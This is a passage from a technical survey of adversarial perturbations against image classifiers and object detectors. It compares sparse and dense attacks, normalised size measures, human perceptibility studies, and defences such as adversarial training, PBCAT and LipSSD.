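On both datasets, doubling the limit cut the number of changed values by more than half but raised L2 by about 30%.

A sparse perturbation can have a smaller L2 norm than a dense one. On CIFAR-10, the sign-step attack that AutoAdversary builds on changed 3,032 of the 3,072 colour values by up to 8/255 each. Its L2 norm was 1.63, three times that of AutoAdversary's sparse version. The difference would be smaller if the dense attack minimised the L2 norm instead of taking sign steps.

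Two perturbations that change the same number of values can also differ in size. On ImageNet, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises L0 changed 5,697 values, about as many as AutoAdversary did at 8/255. Its L2 length was only 1.26, but its largest change averaged 17 intensity levels, compared with 8 for AutoAdversary.

LPIPS can also be high when few pixels change. When removing detections, Sparse-RS had about twice the average LPIPS of PRFA, which had no limit on the number of pixels.

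### Why sparse attacks cap each pixel's change

If an attack minimises only L0, turning a pixel from black to white costs no more than changing it by one level. The larger change usually does more to fool the model, so the attack ends up with a few extreme pixels. Li and colleagues show an example with a limit of 128/255, in which the attack changed only 0.15% of the colour values but the result is easy to see. They therefore add a cap ε:

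minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to the model giving the chosen wrong label and |δ_j| ≤ ε for every colour value j

When an attack caps how much each pixel can change, its pixel count is meaningful only alongside that cap, ε. The AutoAdversary paper compares its attack with others either by giving both the same cap and comparing the counts, or by matching the counts and comparing the largest changes. The 2020 contest had no cap, so its entries can't be compared by pixel count with attacks that had one.

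A cap is a crude way to limit visibility because it allows the same change on a clear sky as on foliage. An attacker can instead include a measure of visibility in the objective. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (Li and Chen, 2020) did this for classifiers with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Without this term, the attack had an average LPIPS of 0.099 and needed 356 queries. Adding the term and searching for its best weight reduced LPIPS to 0.009 but increased the number of queries to 7,678. Both versions could change any pixel and fooled the classifier on every image.

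They also tried allowing changes only outside the object's box, with a fixed weight for the SSIM term. LPIPS fell by 11% to 20% on three classifiers, but a measure of colour difference rose on one and SSIM became slightly worse on another. The success rate also dropped from 100% to between 90% and 95%, so it isn't clear that this restriction made the changes less visible.

### Five published measures of size

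Detector papers often normalise perturbation size before reporting it, and their methods differ. Let K be the number of pixels in the image and k the number in the mask.

- For DAG, Xie and colleagues report the root-mean-square change over all pixels, L2/√K, with colour values between 0 and 1.
- For Pick-Object-Attack, Mohamad Nezami and colleagues report L2/k, the L2 length divided by the mask's area.
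- *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* uses one minus the normalised cross-correlation between the clean and altered images.
- Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, test detectors that find screws. They multiply the fraction of pixels affected by the 95th percentile of the change there, and divide by the largest change their search allows, 48 levels.
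- Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, add up the absolute changes to all colour values and divide by K.

The table shows each measure for a change of 4/255 in every colour channel, first inside a 100 × 100 box in a 640 × 480 image and then over the whole image. The cross-correlation is calculated on the assumption that the changes are randomly positive or negative and that the image's colour values have a standard deviation of 50 levels.

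| Measure | Box | Whole image | Whole image ÷ box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square change | 0.0049 | 0.027 | 5.5 |
| L2 ÷ mask area | 0.00027 | 0.000049 | 0.18 |
| 1 − cross-correlation | 0.00010 | 0.0032 | 31 |
| Area × intensity | 0.0027 | 0.083 | 31 |
| Mean absolute change | 0.0015 | 0.047 | 31 |

The change to the whole image is smaller by the second measure. The L2 length grows only with the square root of the mask's area, but the measure divides it by the area itself, so the score falls as the mask gets larger. Dividing by √k instead would give 0.027 in both cases, which measures the strength of the change inside the mask. A paper can report the mask's area separately.

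The root-mean-square change ranks the two perturbations in the expected order, but it is averaged over all pixels, including those that didn't change. Turning a single pixel of a 640 × 480 image from black to white gives a score of √3/√307,200, or about 0.0031, which is only slightly above the highest of DAG's averages, 0.0027. Xie and colleagues say that such small values guarantee that a perturbation is imperceptible, but one conspicuous pixel can produce a score almost as low.

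The cross-correlation depends on the photograph as well as the perturbation. If v is the variance of the perturbation, s² is the variance of the clean image and the two are uncorrelated, then

1 − NCC = 1 − 1/√(1 + v/s²) ≈ v/(2s²)

The approximation holds for small changes, and it implies that halving the image's contrast roughly quadruples the score of the same perturbation. The measure also subtracts each image's mean, so brightening every pixel equally gives a score of exactly zero, as long as no value reaches white.

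A large change can have a low distortion score. Phuc and colleagues report success rates above 80% at 10% distortion. If that means a score of 0.10, the formula gives a root-mean-square change of 0.48 times the image's standard deviation, or about 24 levels for a standard deviation of 50.

The measure used by Isaku and colleagues gives the same score to a perturbation that covers twice the area at half the intensity, although its L2 length is 29% lower. Perturbations that caused failures had average scores of 0.0039 to 0.0135 on their three detectors. A score of 0.0112 could come from a change of 48 levels over 1.1% of the image or 12 levels over 4.5%. The measure also uses a percentile that leaves out the strongest 5% of the changes. The score depends on the largest change allowed, so the same perturbation would have half the score in a study that allowed changes of up to 96 levels.

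A combined score may also include the amount of searching an attack needs. MohajerAnsari and colleagues multiply the patch's area by the number of queries, so a patch that covers 8% of the image after 100 queries scores the same as one that covers 1% after 800. On YOLOv5 and YOLOS, a large fixed patch had the lowest, and therefore best, score despite being conspicuous.

### Two rankings of the same attacks

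Part of the ranking in the Pick-Object-Attack results reverses depending on what L2 is divided by. Mohamad Nezami and colleagues divide it by the mask's area in one comparison and by the image's area in another. The table gives both averages in thousandths.

| Attack | L2 ÷ image area | L2 ÷ mask area |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, all objects | 1.39 | not reported |
| Targeted, most frequent class | 1.18 | 1.53 |
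| Targeted, most confident class | 1.14 | 10.6 |
| Untargeted, most frequent class | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Untargeted, most confident class | 0.41 | 6.65 |

The paper doesn't state the colour scale, but the numbers make sense only for values from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the whole-image attack would have changed a typical colour value in a 640 × 480 photograph by more than 40% of the range, which is far too much for images with an average SSIM of 94%.

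To compare the confined attacks with the whole-image attack, the researchers divided every L2 length by the area of the image. This is the fairer choice, and it makes all four confined perturbations smaller than the whole-image one. If they had divided by the area of each attack's own mask, the whole-image attack would still have scored about 1.39, but three of the four confined attacks would have scored higher than that.

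The researchers conclude from the second column that the most confident object takes more noise to attack than the most frequent one. The first column gives the opposite order, though by small margins. The most confident class usually has a smaller mask, which raises L2/k even when the change per pixel is the same. A few tiny masks may have greatly affected the average, since the standard deviation for the targeted attack on the most confident class was 28.2, compared with a mean of 10.6.

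### What people notice

A low L-infinity limit or a low LPIPS doesn't prove that a perturbation is invisible to people. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, has an average LPIPS of 0.09 at a limit of 8/255 and 0.24 at 16/255. *RAID* avoids calling either set imperceptible because LPIPS measures distortion, not whether a person notices it.

Automatic measures can also disagree. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), two versions of an attack were equally effective and both had an SSIM of around 0.96, but their LPIPS values were 0.24 and 0.38. JPEG compression had a lower LPIPS than the attack, even though it left significant artefacts.

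Studies with people answer the question more directly, but their results are inconsistent. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people looked at bird photographs, one at a time, and judged whether each had been altered. They recognised most of the images altered by 4/255 and more than 80% of those altered by 8/255. Detector research also commonly uses 8/255 as a limit, for example in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025).

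By contrast, 26 volunteers in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) did no better than chance at a perturbation size of 4/255. They compared clean and altered high-resolution photographs of faces side by side, which should have made the task easier. The bird photographs were 224 × 224 pixels, and the two studies used different attacks. Either difference might explain why the results differ.

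The pattern of a perturbation affects how visible it is, even when the limit is the same. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. These figures are relative, because participants had to choose half of the images. When people judged images from one of the less visible attacks individually, they called 42% altered.

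Confining a change to a small area doesn't by itself hide it. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean images with images containing an adversarial patch. They identified the altered image 94.5% of the time for a standard patch attack, but only 4.2% of the time for an attack that chose both the position and the colours of the patch to make it hard to see.

Attacks with no norm limit, such as those that shift colours or textures, often make noticeable changes. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings and found that people could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones, although earlier papers had described the changes as imperceptible.

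None of these studies used attacks on object detectors, and no comparable recent study seems to have done so. Claims that a perturbation against a detector is invisible rest mostly on example images and automatic measures. Results may also differ for detector images because they often contain several objects and large plain areas.

In video, Jacob and colleagues found that attacks which minimise L1, and so tend to change few pixels, left flickering patches on and behind moving objects. Their own attack favours perturbations built from a few simple row-and-column patterns, which can cover much of the background. They judged these perturbations less conspicuous, but didn't test this with viewers.

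### What a paper has to report

For readers to compare two perturbations, each paper has to give enough detail to recalculate their sizes:

- the image's dimensions, the colour scale, and whether the attack still works after saving the image with 8-bit colours
- the mask's area in pixels, as a share of both the image and the object
- L0, L2 and L-infinity before any normalisation, and any cap on the change to each colour value
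- LPIPS or another perceptual measure, and whether the attack optimised that measure directly.

An L0 figure also needs a stated unit. Li and colleagues count the three colour channels of a pixel separately, so their 320 changes to a CIFAR-10 image could affect from 107 to 320 of its 1,024 pixels (10% to 31%).

Papers also need to define failure in the same way, including the confidence threshold and the objects that the attack must affect. A fall in mAP isn't specific enough, because mAP can fall while the detector still reports something where the object is. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes cases where a patch splits the box around an object into several overlapping boxes. If none of them has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box, the object counts as missed and each new box counts as a false detection.

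Average perturbation sizes should be compared over the same images. Suppose attack A fools a detector on 50 easy images with an L2 length of 1 and fails on 50 hard ones. Attack B also needs a length of 1 on the easy images, but it succeeds on the hard ones with a length of 3. If each paper averages only its successes, the average is 1 for A and 2 for B, even though their perturbations are the same size on every image where both succeed. Reporting the success rate at each size avoids this problem, because it shows that both attacks fool the detector on half the images at a length of 1 and that B fools it on all of them at a length of 3.

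## Does a detector hardened against one perturbation space resist attacks in another?

A detector hardened against one perturbation space usually resists attacks in another only partially. Detectors trained to withstand faint changes to the whole image also withstand faint changes concentrated on objects, but a strong patch often still fools them.

The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the detector on images that an attack has altered. Writing D_θ for a detector with weights θ, the defender looks for the weights that

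minimise the average over images of: max over allowed δ of loss(D_θ(x + M ⊙ δ))

The defender must choose the mask M and the limit on δ before training starts, so the defence relies on an assumption about which pixels the attacker will change. The defender must make the same choice for certification, which proves that no change in a stated set can alter a detection.

If a detector withstands every change of up to 4/255 to the whole image, it also withstands every such change inside the boxes, because the first set includes the second. Neither set includes a patch that turns black pixels white. Training never makes a detector resist every change in a set, so even the smaller set needs testing.

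### Training against faint changes

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, developed a training method that later work has reused. They start with a backbone adversarially trained as an image classifier, then train the whole detector on attacked images, updating the backbone more slowly than the rest.

An attack with a limit of 4/255 cut an unhardened Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO from 62.2 to 0.1, counting a box as correct at an IoU of at least 0.5. The hardened detector kept an mAP of 25.5 under the same attack, but scored only 49.3 on clean images. Starting from an ordinary backbone lowered these scores to 18.6 under attack and 41.2 on clean images.

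A defence can also look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. AARD, an earlier defence for SSD, reportedly scored 41.5 under attack on PASCAL VOC. When Li, Chen and Hu kept the perturbation limit at 8/255 and only made the attack's steps smaller, the score fell to 0.7.

### The same detector against patches and clothing

In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) took a Faster R-CNN hardened with this recipe and tested it against six attacks that hide people. NumbOD and LGP make faint changes to the image. LGP, by Li, Xu and colleagues, penalises changes to the background but doesn't forbid them. AdvPatch puts a patch on each person, and AdvTshirt puts a larger one on a T-shirt. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the clothing with a pattern, and AdvCaT uses only camouflage colours.

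The table gives average precision for detecting people. The last column adds the researchers' own defence, ASD, which blurs regions with unusually strong local contrast before the detector runs. Each attack had full access to the defence it was tested against.

| Attack | Standard training | Hardened against faint changes | Hardened, with ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| NumbOD | 12.3 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
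| LGP | not reported | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| AdvPatch | 37.0 | 55.5 | 88.0 |
| AdvTshirt | 8.9 | 9.6 | 62.0 |
| AdvTexture | 0.2 | 29.1 | 70.1 |
| AdvCaT | 0.3 | 39.6 | 54.6 |

Hardening the detector made the faint attacks almost completely ineffective. It also helped against adversarial clothing, even though the training images contained no strong local changes. However, it made hardly any difference against the T-shirt patch.

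Attacks built on a different detector can make a defence look much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested the hardened detector on videos of people wearing clothing designed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN. It scored 99.0 against AdvTexture and 100 against AdvCaT. The videos differ from the rendered images used for the table, but most of the gap is probably because the clothing wasn't designed to fool the hardened detector.

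### PBCAT: training on two kinds of change at once

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, train a detector on faint changes to the whole image and stronger changes to small areas inside the boxes. For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Give each object's box a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, and choose the patch's position at random, with positions near the centre more likely.
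2. Divide the patch into 64 smaller squares and compute the average size of the gradient in each.
3. Keep the 32 squares with the largest gradients.
4. Allow changes of up to 64/255 in those squares, and add a separate change of up to 4/255 over the whole image.
5. Update both perturbations by the sign of the gradient, and use the same backward pass to update the detector's weights.

The random position stops the detector from learning to infer an object's location from the patch. A patch's side is about 28% of the box's diagonal. In a 100 × 200 box, that is 63 pixels, so the patch covers 20% of the box and the squares that remain cover 10%.

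The table gives average precision for people with Faster R-CNN. Again, each attack had full access to the detector.

| Changes used in training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole image only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole image and square patches | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Whole image and selected squares (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

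Training on patches alone didn't help even against AdvPatch, a patch attack. The training patches could change each pixel value by at most 64 levels, while AdvPatch can use any colours. This difference can't fully explain the result, because the same patches helped a good deal once the training also included whole-image changes.

Adding ordinary square patches to whole-image training improved resistance to AdvPatch but reduced it against both kinds of clothing. Selecting the squares by gradient reversed that loss. Keeping a random half of the squares instead gave a score of only 14.2 against AdvTexture. The comparison with whole-image training is slightly uneven, because that detector came from the earlier work by Li, Chen and Hu. The paper also gives PBCAT's AdvTexture score as 63.3 in some comparisons.

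Doubling the side of the training patches weakened the defence, even against clothing that covers the whole body. In a version with 16 squares per patch, it lowered the score against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6 and against AdvPatch from 78.3 to 63.4. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that strong changes over a large area destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

A box-confined attack on all 80 COCO classes optimised a square covering 1% to 5% of each box. Under this attack, mAP was 18.4 with standard training, 30.7 with whole-image training and 37.8 with PBCAT.

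The benefit of whole-image training depends on the detector. For FCOS, a one-stage detector, whole-image training lowered the score against AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9, while PBCAT raised it to 58.0. DN-DETR, a later version of DETR, scored 0.0 and 0.1 against the two kinds of clothing after whole-image training. With PBCAT, it scored 16.8 against AdvTexture and 56.8 against AdvCaT.

Training with PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clean photographs of people only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4. On rendered people without adversarial clothing, the score rose from 86.4 to 92.5. The paper gives no clean score for all of COCO, where the drop could be much larger. Training against whole-image changes alone lowered the score by only 0.3 points on the photographs of people, but the same recipe lowered Faster R-CNN's score on COCO by about 13 points. PBCAT training took 44 hours on eight graphics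 cards, compared with 34 for whole-image changes alone.

An attacker can also optimise new patches against the hardened detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternates between training patches and hardening YOLOv10, and concludes that adversarial training alone isn't enough against such patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences and found that attacks designed with the defence in mind could substantially bypass them.

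### LipSSD: limiting how far the scores can move

Another approach is to limit how strongly the network can respond to any change. Lébé and colleagues do this in LipSSD, a version of SSD that needs no adversarial examples in training. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every image x and perturbation δ,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. LipSSD therefore uses layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs, except for one pooling layer, which can increase it up to threefold.

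Suppose L is 1 and a candidate box has a raw score of 4 for "dog" and 1 for the next class. A perturbation can shrink this gap of 3 by at most √2 times its own L2 length, so "dog" keeps the highest score for any perturbation shorter than 3/√2, or about 2.1.

Lébé and colleagues present LipSSD as more robust in tests, but they don't claim a certified guarantee for its detections. They leave the part of the network that computes box coordinates unconstrained, so the box may still move. The final output also depends on the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression (NMS).

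All their tests limit the L2 norm of the perturbation. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC, on the driving scenes of KITTI, and on LARD, a set of mostly simulated images of runways seen from landing aircraft.

| Data and L2 limit | Detector | Clean | Attack on classification | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
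| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 |

The constraint lowered clean mAP by 22 points on PASCAL VOC but very little on the other two datasets. The limits are tight, however. KITTI and LARD images had 1024 × 1024 pixels in these tests, so an L2 length of 1 spread evenly over an image changes each colour value by about a seventh of an intensity level.

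Limiting sensitivity also helped robustness carry over between attack goals. Lébé and colleagues trained an ordinary SSD and a less tightly constrained version of LipSSD on the same two attacks, then tested both at an L2 limit of 5. LipSSD did slightly worse against the attacks used in training, but scored 53.7 against a mislabelling attack that neither had trained on, compared with 38.4 for the ordinary SSD.

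### What an L2 bound covers when few pixels change

Every perturbation has an L2 length, so LipSSD's inequality formally applies to sparse and patch attacks too. But a few strong pixel changes can make the perturbation too long for the inequality to be useful. Turning k pixels from black to white gives a length of √(3k). The table compares changes to a 300 × 300 image, the size used for PASCAL VOC.

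| Change | L2 length |
|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every colour value by 1/255 | 2.0 |
| Three pixels from black to white | 3.0 |
| Every colour value by 4/255 | 8.2 |
| A 40 × 40 patch by 64/255 | 17.4 |
| 270 pixels (0.3%) from black to white | 28.5 |

A guarantee up to a length of 3 would therefore rule out attacks that turn one or two pixels from black to white, but not attacks that turn four. Ruling out attacks that turn 270 pixels would require a guarantee up to 28.5, which would also cover changing every colour value in the image by 14 levels.

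Real sparse attacks show the same pattern. When *Out-of-the-box* tested images with several objects, successful removals by Sparse-RS changed only 0.5% of the pixels, but their L2 length was 2.7 times that of removals by Square Attack, which could change the whole image.

Certificates for detectors also apply only to particular perturbation spaces. Lébé and colleagues describe median smoothing, which guarantees boxes and labels against perturbations within an L2 limit but needs about 2,000 runs of the detector per image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which certifies that a localised patch can't hide certain objects, with less than 1% loss of clean performance. That guarantee doesn't cover changes to pixels scattered across the image.

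### Sparse attacks on hardened models

No one seems to have tested a sparse attack in 2025 or 2026 on a detector hardened by adversarial training or a Lipschitz constraint. The published tests cover faint changes, patches and clothing.

The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests an attack that changes a fixed number of pixels in the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. With 10 pixels changed, a standard classifier labelled only 0.1% of the images correctly. With 20 pixels changed, five classifiers trained against L-infinity changes labelled 3.1% to 8.5% correctly, four trained against L2 changes labelled 6.4% to 11.8% correctly, and two trained against sparse changes labelled 34.8% and 58.0% correctly. Robustness to L-infinity and L2 changes did carry over to sparse attacks, but training on sparse changes worked far better.

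Training against L-infinity changes showed less sign of helping against few-pixel attacks on larger photographs. When the attack changed 20 of 50,176 pixels, a standard ResNet-50 still classified 17.2% of the images correctly, compared with 20.3% and 16.9% for two versions trained against L-infinity changes. The comparison may understate the benefit of this training, because the figures also count images that a model got wrong before the attack.

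Even within the sparse space, a classifier can resist one attack much better than another. One of the classifiers trained on sparse changes still classified about 75% of the images correctly under the kind of gradient attack used in its training, but only 35.2% under Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients.

Combining defences may not stop sparse attacks either. ASD detects strong contrast and adversarial training handles faint changes, but widely spaced pixels may escape both. By ASD's formulas, a single white pixel on a black background has a contrast score of 0.87 at the finest scale. Averaging over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood reduces this to 0.096, below the threshold of 0.17, and at coarser scales the score is lower and the threshold higher. ASD would therefore leave the pixel unblurred, even though its change is far larger than those in the detector's training.
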